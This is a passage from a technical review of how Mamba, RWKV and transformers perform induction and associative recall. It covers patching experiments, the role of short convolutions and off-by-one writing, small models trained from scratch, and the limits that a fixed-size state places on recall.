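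In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues looked for the position where the information enters that state. A Mamba layer builds its state from the inputs $c_t$ at all earlier positions, so they replaced these inputs one at a time in layer 17. The position that mattered was the one after [B], where the replacement caused a drop of 9.1 to 16.8 logits. At [B] itself, the change was at most 0.01. In the example, layer 17 would write the information about "sat" into its state at "on".

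The third experiment separates the input at that position into contributions from individual tokens. The short convolution computes this input from four tokens, here "The cat sat on". Replacing the contribution of [B] to the convolution caused a loss of 9.1 to 15.2 logits when the corrupted sequence had a different [B]. Replacing the contribution of [A] caused a loss of 8.3 to 11.4 logits when the corrupted sequence had a different [A] instead. The convolution therefore combines [A] and [B] before the layer updates its state.

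The table shows the average change in the logit of [B] for each replacement in layer 17.

| Distance between the two [A]s | State before the second [A] | Input at the position after [B] | Contribution of [B] | Contribution of [A] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −9.7 | −9.7 | −9.1 | −8.3 |
| 16 | −8.1 | −11.3 | −15.2 | −9.4 |
| 32 | −8.7 | −16.8 | −14.0 | −11.4 |
| 64 | −10.2 | −10.6 | −13.7 | −9.1 |
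| 128 | −8.4 | −9.1 | −9.5 | −9.0 |

The effect of layer 17's state hardly depends on distance. At a distance of 128, the layer updates its state 125 times between writing the pair and reaching the second [A]. If the factor $F_a$ were 0.9 at each update, only about two millionths of the original entry would remain. To retain even half of it, the layer needs an average factor of about 0.994. Layer 17 therefore probably preserves this information, although normalisation in later layers could hide some loss. In layer 20, the effect falls steadily from 2.0 at a distance of 8 to 0.7 at 128.

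Some differences within the table are hard to explain. At a distance of 32, replacing one input lowers the result by 16.8 logits, but replacing the whole state that contains this input lowers it by only 8.7. The tables give averages without a measure of spread, so differences of a few logits may mean little. The main pattern is much clearer, since the effect is almost zero at [B] and at least 9 logits one position later.

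### How one layer can store and retrieve a pair

The experiments fit a simple account of what layer 17 does. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, describe Mamba's state as two-dimensional, which makes it possible to think of it as a table. In the notation used here, the update and the reading step are roughly

$$h_t=F_a(c_t)\circ h_{t-1}+b_t\,v_t^{\top},\qquad \text{out}_t=q_t^{\top}h_t.$$

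The layer computes the vectors $b_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ from $c_t$. The vector $b_t$ acts as a key and determines which rows of the table the layer writes to. The vector $v_t$ is the value it writes, and $q_t$ determines which rows it reads.

Suppose the keys for "cat" and "mat" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and ignore decay and the other words. At "on", the layer writes the value for "sat" under the key for "cat", which puts it in the first row. Two positions after "mat", it writes the value for the full stop in the second row. At the second "cat", the query is (1, 0), so the layer reads the first row and gets the value for "sat". If the text ended in another "mat" instead, the query would be (0, 1) and the layer would get the value for the full stop.

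Real keys usually overlap. If the key for "mat" were (0.6, 0.8), the second "cat" would retrieve "sat" plus 0.6 times the full stop. "Sat" would still have the larger weight, but each additional pair with an overlapping key would add interference.

In this account, one layer performs both association and retrieval, whereas the induction circuit in a transformer needs two:

| | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
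|---|---|---|
| Association | A previous-token head copies [A] to the position of [B] | The short convolution in layer 17 combines [A] and [B] at the position after [B] |
| Storage | The keys and values of every position | The recurrent state of layer 17 |
| Retrieval | An induction head in a later layer matches the second [A] to the stored key | Layer 17 reads its state at the second [A] |

Part of the third experiment supports the claim about association. If an earlier Mamba layer worked like a previous-token head, the vector at [B] would already contain information about [A] when it reached layer 17. Replacing that vector with one from a sequence with a different [A] should then lower the logit of [B] considerably. The logit changed by between −1.5 and +0.7, so layer 17 seems to get most of its information about [A] from its own convolution.

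The evidence for the reading step is less direct. Wang and colleagues do not report patching the query at the second [A]. However, changing the first [A] in the stored pair made [B] much less likely, even though [B] was still there. This would be expected if the model retrieves [B] by comparing the stored [A] with the current one.

The circuit is also relatively late in the model, since layer 17 (counting from 0) is about three quarters of the way through the 24 layers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads in transformers generally appear in early-middle layers. The matched SAE features from the same study by Wang and colleagues were mostly at proportional depths, but induction may be an exception. Checking this would require locating the induction heads in Pythia-160M.

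### Off-by-one writing

Mamba tends to write information about a token one position later, which Wang and colleagues call the off-by-one motif. The architecture does not require this delay, since at "sat" the convolution already covers both "sat" and the word before it. Because of the delay, the layer has to wait until "on", where it takes the key from two tokens back and the value from one token back.

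The first preprint by Wang and colleagues describes Mamba as combining the information at [B], where a transformer stores it. This appears to be a mistake, because the preprint's tables show the effect one position after [B], and the conference version corrects the wording.

The delay also occurs outside random sequences, as Mamba writes names one position late in a name-tracking task. Wang and colleagues say they do not know why the delay arises or what purpose it serves.

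Training Mamba with a shorter convolution would test how much it relies on the delay. With a window of three tokens, the convolution at "on" would still reach "cat". With a window of two, it would reach only "sat" and "on", so the model would have to write the pair at "sat" or have an earlier layer move "cat" forward. If it learned induction just as easily, the delay would probably be an incidental result of training that matters little to the algorithm.

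Because of this delay, a researcher who patches Mamba expecting the transformer's pattern might replace only the input at "sat" in layer 17, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the layer does not use the word.

### Whether this is the same algorithm

Wang and colleagues say both models use the same algorithm for induction because both combine information from neighbouring tokens, store it as a key and a value, and retrieve it when the key appears again. This description leaves out which components perform these steps and where.

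This description is general, but some transformers perform induction in a way that doesn't fit it. Olsson and colleagues describe a mechanism in GPT-2 in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends to the token there. At the second "cat", the model would find position 2 and look up position 3, without ever having to store "cat" together with "sat".

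The experiments on Mamba could have revealed a mechanism like this but did not. Mamba combines the two tokens in layer 17, long before the second [A] appears. In this respect it is closer to the textbook circuit, with its previous-token head, than to the circuit in GPT-2. Because the two transformer circuits differ, "the same algorithm as transformers" is also too broad a description. Wang and colleagues report no patching experiments on Pythia-160M, so they compare Mamba with a circuit from the literature rather than with the transformer in their own study.

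It is also unclear how much of Mamba's induction the circuit explains. A drop of 9 logits is large, but the study does not include a figure for how far the logit of [B] would fall if the whole sequence were corrupted. The circuit would account for nearly all of the induction if that figure were 10, but only about half if it were 20.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the simple account of induction in a small transformer. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is correct, and measures how much of the model's performance survives. An account close to the one by Olsson and colleagues explained only 35% of the loss, while a somewhat more general one explained 89%. The heads also used information that reached them through paths other than the previous-token heads. The simple account was not wrong, but it left out much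 of what the heads did, and something similar could easily be true of layer 17.

Three features of the experimental design could also hide parts of the circuit:

- *Blocked paths.* In the first experiment, the effect of a patch could not pass through the recurrent states of other layers. If a layer contributes only by preparing information for the state of layer 17, it will look irrelevant.
- *One direction.* The researchers put corrupted activations into a clean run, which shows that the clean prediction depends on them. They do not report the reverse test, in which clean activations from layer 17 would have to restore [B] in a corrupted run.
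- *One logit.* They report the logit of [B] but not that of [B′]. If [B′] became the most likely token after the patch, this would show that the state determines which token the model predicts.

Layer 12 may be one thing the main account leaves out. Replacing its state lowered the logit of [B] by 2.2 at a distance of 64 and by 1.9 at 128, but had small and inconsistent effects at shorter distances. Wang and colleagues mention only layer 20 as a secondary contributor, although layer 12's effect at a distance of 128 is about three times that of layer 20. Layer 12 could be part of a separate route for distant tokens, or the effect could be noise.

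The random sequences limit the conclusion in another way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) argues that language models can copy text either token by token or in larger meaningful units, using their understanding of the language. Random tokens do not form meaningful units, so the experiments on Mamba can only have tested token-by-token copying. Barez and colleagues also point out that induction becomes more complex in larger transformers with more layers and MLPs. The Mamba circuit comes from one model with 130 million parameters, and the experiments at 2.8 billion parameters covered only SAE features.

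Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative and that they have not measured the circuits' similarity with automated tools. There is good evidence that Mamba-130M associates [A] with [B] in layer 17 and retrieves [B] from there. This supports a shared algorithm at the level of these two steps but does not show that the steps work the same way in detail.

### What RWKV can do in context

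Wang and colleagues compared SAE features in RWKV but did not trace a circuit in it. Some evidence about RWKV's behaviour comes from Akyürek and colleagues, who trained ten architectures, including a transformer, Mamba and RWKV, from scratch on synthetic tasks.

One of the tasks was associative recall, which requires the same two steps as induction. RWKV learned it with 5,000 training examples, as did every other neural model except S4, a predecessor of Mamba. With fewer examples, RWKV was among the weaker models. This suggests that RWKV can learn to associate and retrieve, but needs more data than a transformer.

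For the main task, which was harder, Akyürek and colleagues generated a small artificial language for each sequence, with its own rules about which symbols can follow each other. The model read 10 to 20 strings in that language and had to predict symbols that the rules allow. Each language was new, so the model had to infer its rules from the strings. Transformers did much better than all other architectures. Without a very large training set, most of the others did worse than a simple program that takes the last one or two symbols and counts which symbols followed them earlier in the sequence.

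When an eight-layer transformer solved the task, heads in two early layers attended to the previous token, and a head in a later layer attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the last two tokens. This extends the induction circuit from matching one token to matching two. The finding is based on attention maps, which RWKV does not have.

They also trained probes to recover, from a model's internal vectors, how often a given symbol had followed the current context. For contexts of one or two symbols, the probes worked best on transformers. RetNet (a recurrent model related to attention) and Mamba came next when the probe only had to detect whether a combination had occurred at all. They do not single out RWKV in discussing these results, and even a successful probe would not reveal a circuit.

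Akyürek and colleagues took two recurrent models and added layers that look up earlier matches in a fixed way. In GLA, a recurrent model with input-dependent decay, a layer that matches one token raised accuracy from 0.53 to 0.82. Another layer that matches two tokens raised it to 0.93, the same accuracy as the transformer's. Looking up earlier matches was therefore much of what GLA had been missing. They did not run this experiment on RWKV.

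The results may also underestimate RWKV. The appendix describes RWKV as computing keys and values from the current token alone, without the token shift. If the trained model also omitted the token shift, it lacked the most obvious way to associate a token with the one before it.

### How token shift could support induction

Token shift could take over the role of the previous-token head. The architecture allows this, though no experiment has confirmed it. The equations in *RWKVQuant* (2025) give the key and the value separate mixing weights, so a layer could learn to take the key mostly from the previous token and the value mostly from the current one. At "sat", it would then store the value for "sat" under a key for "cat". The same would be possible in RWKV-7, because the published code in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) keeps these separate weights.

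*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) modifies transformer attention so that keys and values can also draw on the previous token. The modified models learn induction faster and need fewer layers for it. RWKV has a similar mechanism built in. The results make it more plausible that RWKV uses this mechanism for induction, but they do not show that it does, because they come from attention models.

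Retrieval is harder to explain, especially in RWKV-4, where the second "cat" can only scale whole channels and cannot select an earlier token. RWKV-4 could still perform induction if different channels stored what followed different words.

Suppose there is no decay and, in one group of channels, the key is 4 when the previous token is "cat" and 0 otherwise. By position 9, "sat" has a weight of $e^4$ in these channels and the other eight tokens have a weight of 1 each, so "sat" makes up 87% of the average, as in the earlier example of an attention head. In a second group, where the key is high after "mat", the full stop could dominate in the same way. At the second "cat", the receptance would let the first group's output through and block the second's.

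This cannot work with a separate group of channels for every token, because a model has far more tokens than channels. Tokens would have to share channels in different combinations, so the pairs would interfere with each other. This may be one reason RWKV needed more data in the associative recall experiments.

Later versions have a state that is better suited to retrieval. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a review of recurrent architectures, describes how RWKV-5 introduced a matrix-shaped state and RWKV-6 made the mixing of tokens depend on the data. It also points out that a fixed-size state still limits exact recall of a particular earlier token. For RWKV-7, *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (2025) gives the update

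$$S_t=S_{t-1}\big(\operatorname{diag}(w_t)-k_t^{\top}(a_t\circ k_t)\big)+v_t^{\top}k_t.$$

The last term stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$. The bracket decays the old state and removes part of what it holds under that key, and $a_t$ controls how much is removed. Without decay and removal, the output at position $t$ is roughly the sum of all earlier values, each weighted by $r_t\cdot k_i$, so the receptance $r_t$ acts like a query. If the key at "sat" represents "cat", the second "cat" can retrieve "sat" directly.

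The removal term could make RWKV-7 behave differently from an induction head. If a text contains "cat sat" and later "cat lay", an induction head can attend to both "sat" and "lay" at the next "cat". RWKV-7 may have overwritten "sat" with "lay", because it stored both words under the same key.

### A test for RWKV

The experiments by Wang and colleagues would need few changes for RWKV. A researcher would first replace the state just before the second [A], one layer at a time. In RWKV-4, this means replacing both running sums together, because the output depends on their ratio. If replacing the state in one layer had a much larger effect than in the others, the researcher would then patch the key and the value separately at each position.

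If the hypothesis is right, the effect should appear at [B] itself. Changing [A] should have its effect through the key, and changing [B] through the value. A single RWKV layer cannot write the pair one position late, as Mamba does, because its token shift at "on" covers only "sat" and "on". If the effect did appear at "on", an earlier layer must have moved the information about "cat" forward, and RWKV would need more than one layer for induction, as a transformer does.

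## Associative recall in small models trained from scratch

The patching experiments on Mamba-130M located an induction circuit in a trained model, but they can't show whether Mamba needs that circuit or would have learned a different one with other components or training data. Testing this requires training new models and changing one thing at a time, which is practical only for small models and simple tasks. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, did this with seven architectures on an artificial task called associative recall.

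### The task and the seven architectures

In associative recall, a model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to produce the matching value. Arora and colleagues give the example "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the last C is the query and the correct next token is 3.

Each sequence in the main experiment had one query and 32 key-value pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values. Keys and values came from separate sets. They were paired at random in every sequence, so a model could not memorise that C goes with 3. The models were trained only to predict the answer to the query.

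All the models in the main experiment had two layers, with a residual stream of 16 to 256 numbers. The architectures were:

- *Attention*, an ordinary transformer.
- *Mamba*.
- *DeltaNet*, a recurrent model that removes what its state holds under a key before it writes a new value there.
- *Based*, which alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that can run as a recurrent state.
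- *H3*, *Hyena* and *BaseConv*, which rely mainly on long convolutions. These mix tokens from the whole text with weights that do not depend on what the text contains.

RWKV was not among them. DeltaNet is probably its closest relative here, because RWKV-7 also removes old content before it writes.

### Restoring a corrupted key

To trace how a model finds the answer, Arora and colleagues used interchange interventions. They first replaced the key in the list, so that the example might read "A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C". The list no longer contains a value for C, and the probability of 3 collapses. They then ran the model on this corrupted sequence again, but restored the residual stream between the two layers at a single position to what it had been for the intact sequence. There are three positions of interest:

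- *The key* (the first C). If the answer returns, the first layer has not yet moved the information, and the second layer does all the work.
- *The value* (3). If the answer returns, the first layer has copied the key to the position of its value, and the second layer uses it there. This is how the previous-token head and the induction head work together in a transformer, and Arora and colleagues call it induction.
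- *The query* (the last C). If the answer returns, the first layer has already fetched it.

They call the first and third cases direct retrieval, because a single layer does everything. The table gives the largest models' average probability of the correct answer, in per cent.

| Architecture | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
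| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In every model that learned the task, restoring one position recovers almost the whole answer, and restoring either of the other two has almost no effect. That position is the value's in Attention and Based, and the query's in Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena. BaseConv and H3 did not learn the task at any size. BaseConv's 8.5% is barely above the 7.8% that remains after corruption, so it hardly uses the key.

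Model size made little difference to the mechanism. Based performed slightly better with 128 dimensions, at 98.9%, and restoring the value still recovered its performance. The one exception was a Mamba with 32 dimensions, where restoring the key recovered 70.9 of 74.4%. That model also used direct retrieval, but in its second layer.

A one-layer Mamba solved the task with 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% for two layers, which is consistent with a single layer performing the whole task in Mamba. Attention and Based both failed with one layer, as expected if they need one layer for association and another for retrieval. In three-layer Mamba models, retrieval usually took place in the first layer, sometimes in the last and never in the middle.

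### Inside the Mamba layer

These interventions change only what passes between layers, so they cannot show how a single layer finds the answer, and "direct retrieval" describes only where the answer appears. To look inside a Mamba layer, Arora and colleagues corrupted the key again and restored the short convolution's output at one position, before it entered the recurrent state.

Ten of their Mamba models had learned the task to a meaningful degree. In one of them, restoring the second-layer convolution at the value brought back the answer. In the other nine, restoring the first-layer convolution at the *next key* (F in the example) brought it back. The convolution at F covers "2 C 3 F", so it can combine C and 3 before the layer writes them into its state.

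The next key is one position after the value, the same place where Wang and colleagues found that Mamba-130M writes its pairs. Off-by-one writing therefore also develops in tiny models trained only on random pairs, so it does not depend on natural text or on one particular pretrained model. Arora and colleagues describe it as unusual but do not explain it.

### A strict and a wide definition of induction

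Arora and colleagues first report that Mamba does not solve the task by induction, and later that it does, using a different definition of induction each time. Mamba does not meet the strict definition, in which one layer stores the key at the position of its value and a later layer uses it. It does meet the broader definition, which requires only association followed by retrieval, regardless of which components do this or where.

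Whether a model meets the strict definition depends partly on how its architecture groups components into layers. Based and Mamba both use a short convolution to associate keys with values and a longer-range component to retrieve the values. In Based, the convolution is a separate layer, so the key-value pair passes through the residual stream, where an intervention can detect it. In Mamba, the convolution and the recurrent state belong to the same layer, so the pair never appears between layers. Putting them in separate layers would bring Mamba much closer to meeting the strict definition, although Mamba would still write the pair one position late.

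The wide definition has the opposite problem, because almost any recurrent model that solves the task meets it. When the query arrives, the model's state is all it retains of the list, so it can answer only if it has already associated C with 3 in that state. Finding that such a model performs induction in the wide sense therefore adds very little to knowing that it solves the task.

A transformer does not have to store the pair before the query arrives, because it can still look up every earlier token at that point. The GPT-2 mechanism described earlier, for example, never stores the pair.

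The more informative findings are which component makes the association and at which position. Mamba differs from attention in both.

### Whether Mamba needs its convolution

Arora and colleagues also trained Mamba models with convolution windows of three, two and one instead of the default four, and some with no convolution. Models with a window of one failed, as did those with no convolution, and performance jumped when the window increased from one to two. With a window of one, the convolution only rescales each token and cannot bring in the previous one.

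The success with a window of two also shows that off-by-one writing is unnecessary, because that window is too short for it. The delay in ordinary Mamba models is therefore probably incidental, at least on this task.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how a Mamba layer with a window of two can perform recall. They removed the gates, the decay and the other nonlinear parts. What remains is a convolution followed by a state that adds up everything written into it. If $x_\tau$ is the vector for the token at position $\tau$ and $q$ is the vector for the query, the output of their idealised layer is

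$$y=\sum_{\tau} x_\tau\,\langle x_{\tau-1},q\rangle.$$

The term in angle brackets measures how well the query matches the token *before* position $\tau$. If the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular and have length 1, the match in the example is 1 at the position after the first C and 0 everywhere else, so the sum contains only the vector for 3. Real vectors overlap, so the other pairs add some interference.

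To check whether training leads to this solution, Koren and colleagues multiplied out the weights of a trained linear Mamba. At each stored position, the model compared the query almost exclusively with the preceding token and took its output almost exclusively from the token at that position. This is more direct evidence about the reading step than Wang and colleagues had for Mamba-130M.

The simplified layer also failed completely without its convolution because, with neither decay nor convolution, the state is a sum with one term per token. "A 2 C 3" and "A 3 C 2" therefore produce the same state, which doesn't record which value belongs to which key.

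A full Mamba layer does have decay, so this argument does not apply to it. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, report that a one-layer Mamba reached 99% on multi-query recall, where the model has to recall many pairs from each list, and still reached 98% without its convolution. This contradicts Arora and colleagues' conclusion that Mamba needs short convolutions for associative recall.

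One possible explanation is the amount of training. Arora and colleagues trained on about 100,000 sequences with one query each for 16 epochs, or about 1.6 million answers in total. Okpekpe and Orvieto used about as many sequences, but with 4 to 64 queries each and for 50 epochs, so their models trained on between 20 and 320 million answers. Mamba may still be able to learn the task without a convolution, but much more slowly.

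Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba's accuracy was close to zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect within a narrow range, while two-layer transformers succeeded over a much wider range. Arora and colleagues trained about 200 models per experiment, covering seven architectures and five sizes. That leaves about six learning rates for each combination, spread over a thousandfold range, so they could easily have missed a narrow range in which Mamba works without a convolution.

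It is still not obvious how a single layer could perform associative recall. At the next step, the layer multiplies what it wrote at C by a decay factor that depends on 3, so the state contains some information about the pair. But the same factor also multiplies everything the layer stored earlier, which should make long lists very hard to recover. Okpekpe and Orvieto measured accuracy and did not trace the mechanism, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

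The narrow range of learning rates also makes the ranking of architectures less reliable. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), the paper that introduced Mamba-2, reports that the original Mamba struggles with multi-query recall and that Mamba-2 is much better even with a state of the same size. But Okpekpe and Orvieto got the original Mamba to solve the task with a finer search over learning rates. The low scores of Hyena and H3 in Arora and colleagues' results may also come partly from training. The tracing results are more reliable because they come from models that did learn the task.

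The convolution can also take over association in a transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer transformer reached 2% on multi-query recall, but 99% with a convolution on its keys. At the position of 3, the attention key then also contains C, so the query can match it without a previous-token head. A convolution on the queries alone did not help, which makes sense because the query already contains the right token. A convolution on the values alone also reached 99%, which is harder to explain because changing the values does not help the query find the right position.

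Training curves are a poor substitute for tracing a model's mechanism, because they show little about what the mechanism is or even whether the model has found one that works. Olsson and colleagues had linked a sudden change in the loss to the formation of induction heads. Okpekpe and Orvieto saw such a change in Mamba, which solved the task, but also in one-layer attention, which never did. Hyena learned the task without a sudden change.

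### Associative Treecall

In associative recall, the value always comes directly after its key, so a short convolution is ideal for the task, but language is rarely so regular. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the next word should be "John". If the text instead began "John decided to have chicken", the related words would be further apart, and a model that relies on a fixed distance would fail.

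They therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates the text. Each rule of the grammar replaces one symbol with a short sequence, and the last symbol in that sequence is the parent of the others. If one rule turns S into "X k m" and another turns X into "g h t", together they generate the string "g h t k m". The parent of g and h is t, and the parent of t and k is m. After reading the string, the model receives a symbol such as g and must output its parent, here t. The parent is two tokens away from g but only one from h, and with nested rules it can be much farther away.

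On this task, Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every size. The mechanisms were mostly the same as before. Attention and Based used induction in the strict sense, and so did BaseConv, which had failed at associative recall. The others used direct retrieval, in either the first or the second layer.

However, Mamba no longer depended on its convolution. Without it, the largest Mamba model still gave the correct answer a probability of 93.4%, slightly more than Based (92.2%) and BaseConv (89.7%). Its mechanism also changed. After corruption, the model now recovered the answer mainly when Arora and colleagues restored the *value*, as in attention. The first layer moved information about the key to the value's position, and the second layer retrieved it from there.

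A recurrent state can take over the role of the previous-token head if it works as a short-term memory. When the first layer reaches t, its state still contains traces of g and h, and the layer can add them to the residual stream at that position. Mamba can therefore learn induction even in the strict sense, but whether it does depends on the task and the other available components.

This result also weakens the claim that Mamba needs a convolution for associative recall. A two-layer Mamba without one can evidently associate tokens, including neighbouring ones, since many parents in Treecall directly follow one of their children. It is therefore more likely that the model fails at associative recall because it doesn't learn the solution than because it can't represent it. But the tasks differ in difficulty, because Treecall used 20 symbols and associative recall used 8,192.

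In Treecall, unlike in associative recall, a model can guess some answers without reading the text, because some parents are more likely than others under a given grammar. Even with a corrupted key, the models still gave the correct answer a probability well above zero. To measure how much the models had memorised, Arora and colleagues left 20% of the possible query-answer pairs out of the training data and tested the models on them. The largest transformer was 95.6% accurate on familiar pairs but 68.1% accurate on new ones. Mamba relied more on memorisation than the other architectures, and H3 beat it on new pairs at three of the five sizes. Mamba's lead in the main experiment therefore partly reflects how well it learned the grammar. The mechanisms were largely the same for familiar and new pairs, so the tracing results do not seem to depend on memorisation.

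### What the convolution makes harder

The convolution lets Mamba easily combine neighbouring tokens, but it also makes the result depend on their order. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, argue that this makes it hard for Mamba to recognise a sequence in reverse.

Suppose that a convolution gives the oldest of three tokens a weight of 0.2, the middle one 0.3 and the newest 0.5. If the tokens a, b and c are perpendicular unit vectors, "a b c" becomes (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and "c b a" becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A query made from "c b a" has a dot product of 0.38 with a stored copy of "c b a", but only 0.29 with a stored "a b c". A layer that retrieves the best match will therefore choose the copy over the reversed sequence, unless it learns to compensate for the order.

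Chen and colleagues tested associative recall with a matching task. Each sequence listed three numbers, such as 28, 92 and 37, in five of their six possible orders. It ended with one of these five orderings reversed, and the model had to say where the original was. The task is harder than it looks for a model that matches by similarity, because in four out of five cases the list also contains an exact copy of the reversed ordering, which is the wrong answer.

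A standard Mamba fitted the training data perfectly but was no better than guessing on new sequences, and nearly every version with two to five layers failed the same way. A two-layer transformer solved the task. A two-layer Mamba also solved it with an added connection that carries the original tokens past the convolution into the recurrent part and an added embedding that marks each token's position.

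Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem is the convolution, not the recurrent state. The modified Mamba shows that a recurrent state can match reversed sequences. The evidence that the convolution is the problem is weaker, because the model received two changes at once and Chen and colleagues note that the position embedding plays a significant role. Some of Mamba's difficulty may come from missing information about position.

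Another experiment isolates the convolution better. The tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 stood for shifts of +5, +1, −2 and −8, and a pair of tokens applied both shifts to a number. The one exception was the pair "3 4", which meant −6 in the training data instead of −10. The training data left out "4 3". Given that pair, a model that adds the two shifts will shift the number by −10, while one that treats the order as irrelevant will shift it by −6.

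Mamba strongly preferred −10. Chen and colleagues tested how it obtained the information by blocking what later tokens could receive from the number and the two shift tokens through the recurrent state. The answers hardly changed, so the convolution had carried the information. When they set all the convolution's weights to 1, so that it could no longer distinguish the order of the tokens, Mamba came to prefer −6.

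Preferring −10 is hardly a defect, because adding the two shifts is at least as sensible as copying an exception. A variant of the task gives better evidence of a limitation. Every pair in it meant the same in both orders, and a model could work out "4 3" only from that symmetry. Mamba learned "3 4" perfectly but failed on "4 3".

Chen and colleagues also added a convolution to a transformer and report that it then showed a similar preference for adding the shifts. If so, this bias comes with the convolution rather than with the absence of attention. Mamba and a transformer may therefore behave differently because of components other than the recurrent state and attention.

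### How far the results apply to language models

The best evidence that these small models resemble real language models is the off-by-one writing. Arora and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both found it, using different models, different training data and somewhat different interventions, so the two circuits are probably related.

The circuit's depth in small models does not predict its depth in a pretrained language model. Most of the small Mamba models solve the task in their first layer, while Mamba-130M uses layer 17 of 24. A language model may first need its earlier layers for other processing, such as combining the pieces of a word, which a model trained only on recall does not have to do.

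The tasks also leave out much of what makes retrieval difficult in language. In the associative recall experiments by Arora and colleagues, each token is always a key or always a value, and the model trains only on predicting the answer. A language model has to predict every token, and a word such as "chicken" can be a key in one sentence and a value in the next. The same architecture can also learn different mechanisms for associative recall and Treecall, so training on ordinary text may well lead to a third, or to several at once.

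In their one direct comparison with pretrained models, Koren and colleagues gave Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters lists of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values, then asked for one of the values. Accuracy fell at every model size as the lists became longer, as it does in small models. Many different mechanisms could produce this similarity in behaviour, and Koren and colleagues say it remains to be established whether their results apply directly to language modelling. Arora and colleagues also name their reliance on synthetic tasks as a limitation.

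No one has traced how RWKV performs recall. Koren and colleagues list RWKV among the architectures to study in the future. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained it on multi-query recall but measured only accuracy. In a comparison of position embeddings, RWKV recalled between 19% and 24% of the values, while Mamba recalled 99%.

The experiments with shorter convolutions suggest that RWKV's difficulty is more likely to lie in retrieval or training than in association. Its token shift reaches as far back as a convolution with a window of two, which was enough for Mamba. Researchers could test whether token shift makes the association by training small RWKV models with and without it and restoring a corrupted key in each. If it does, the models without it should either fail or use two layers, as Mamba did on Treecall.

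## Retrieval from context in larger pretrained and hybrid models

A small recurrent model can learn associative recall if it is trained only on that task. Larger recurrent models trained on ordinary text can also retrieve information from a prompt, but less reliably than transformers.

### The recall gap

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this weakness matters in ordinary text. They are a different group from the one that ran the recall experiments in the previous section. They pretrained 17 language models, including RWKV models, and looked for tokens that a model could predict by recall. If a text contains "Hakuna Matata means no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata means no", the second "worries" is such a token. They counted a token if it completed a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text but at most 1,250 times in the training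 data, so that the model was unlikely to have memorised the pair.

Only 6.4% of tokens met this condition, yet they accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between attention and the other architectures. For RWKV they accounted for the whole gap:

| Model | All tokens | Recalled tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, 125 million parameters | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| RWKV, 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
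| Attention, 360 million | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV, 351 million | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |

RWKV was slightly better than attention on the other tokens. The group also tested public models with up to 7 billion parameters on a partly artificial recall task. RWKV's performance fell sharply as the number of queries in a text increased, while attention's stayed consistent. These results are for the original RWKV from Peng and colleagues, whose memory has no query, so later versions may do better.

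### What a fixed-size state can hold

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit that applies to any model with a fixed-size state, including Mamba and RWKV. The task is to copy a random string. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state. If two strings lead to the same state, the model gives the same output for both, and at least one copy is wrong. A model with $|S|$ possible states can therefore copy at most $|S|$ different strings. With $D$ possible tokens and strings of length $L$, this gives

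$$\text{error}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{|S|}{D^{L}}.$$

For example, a state of 10 bits has 1,024 possible values, but there are $26^3=17{,}576$ strings of three letters, so a model with this state can copy at most 5.8% of them. Each additional letter multiplies the number of strings by 26, so the state would need another 4.7 bits per letter to copy the same share. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues prove that two layers are enough for a transformer to copy very long random strings, using a form of induction that matches the last few tokens instead of just one.

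Real states are much larger than 10 bits. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state could in principle store about 2,000 tokens. The proof therefore rules out copying only for long texts, and it does not show how trained models use their capacity.

Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and transformers needed about a hundredth of the examples that Mamba needed. In another task, the model received a text and a short sequence from it, and had to output what followed that sequence. When the sequence came after the text, Mamba did poorly on texts longer than those in training. When the sequence came first, Mamba handled longer texts perfectly, because it could look for the sequence while processing the text and ignore everything else. Evidently,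 Mamba can find a given sequence in a text but has difficulty storing a whole text before it receives the sequence to look for.

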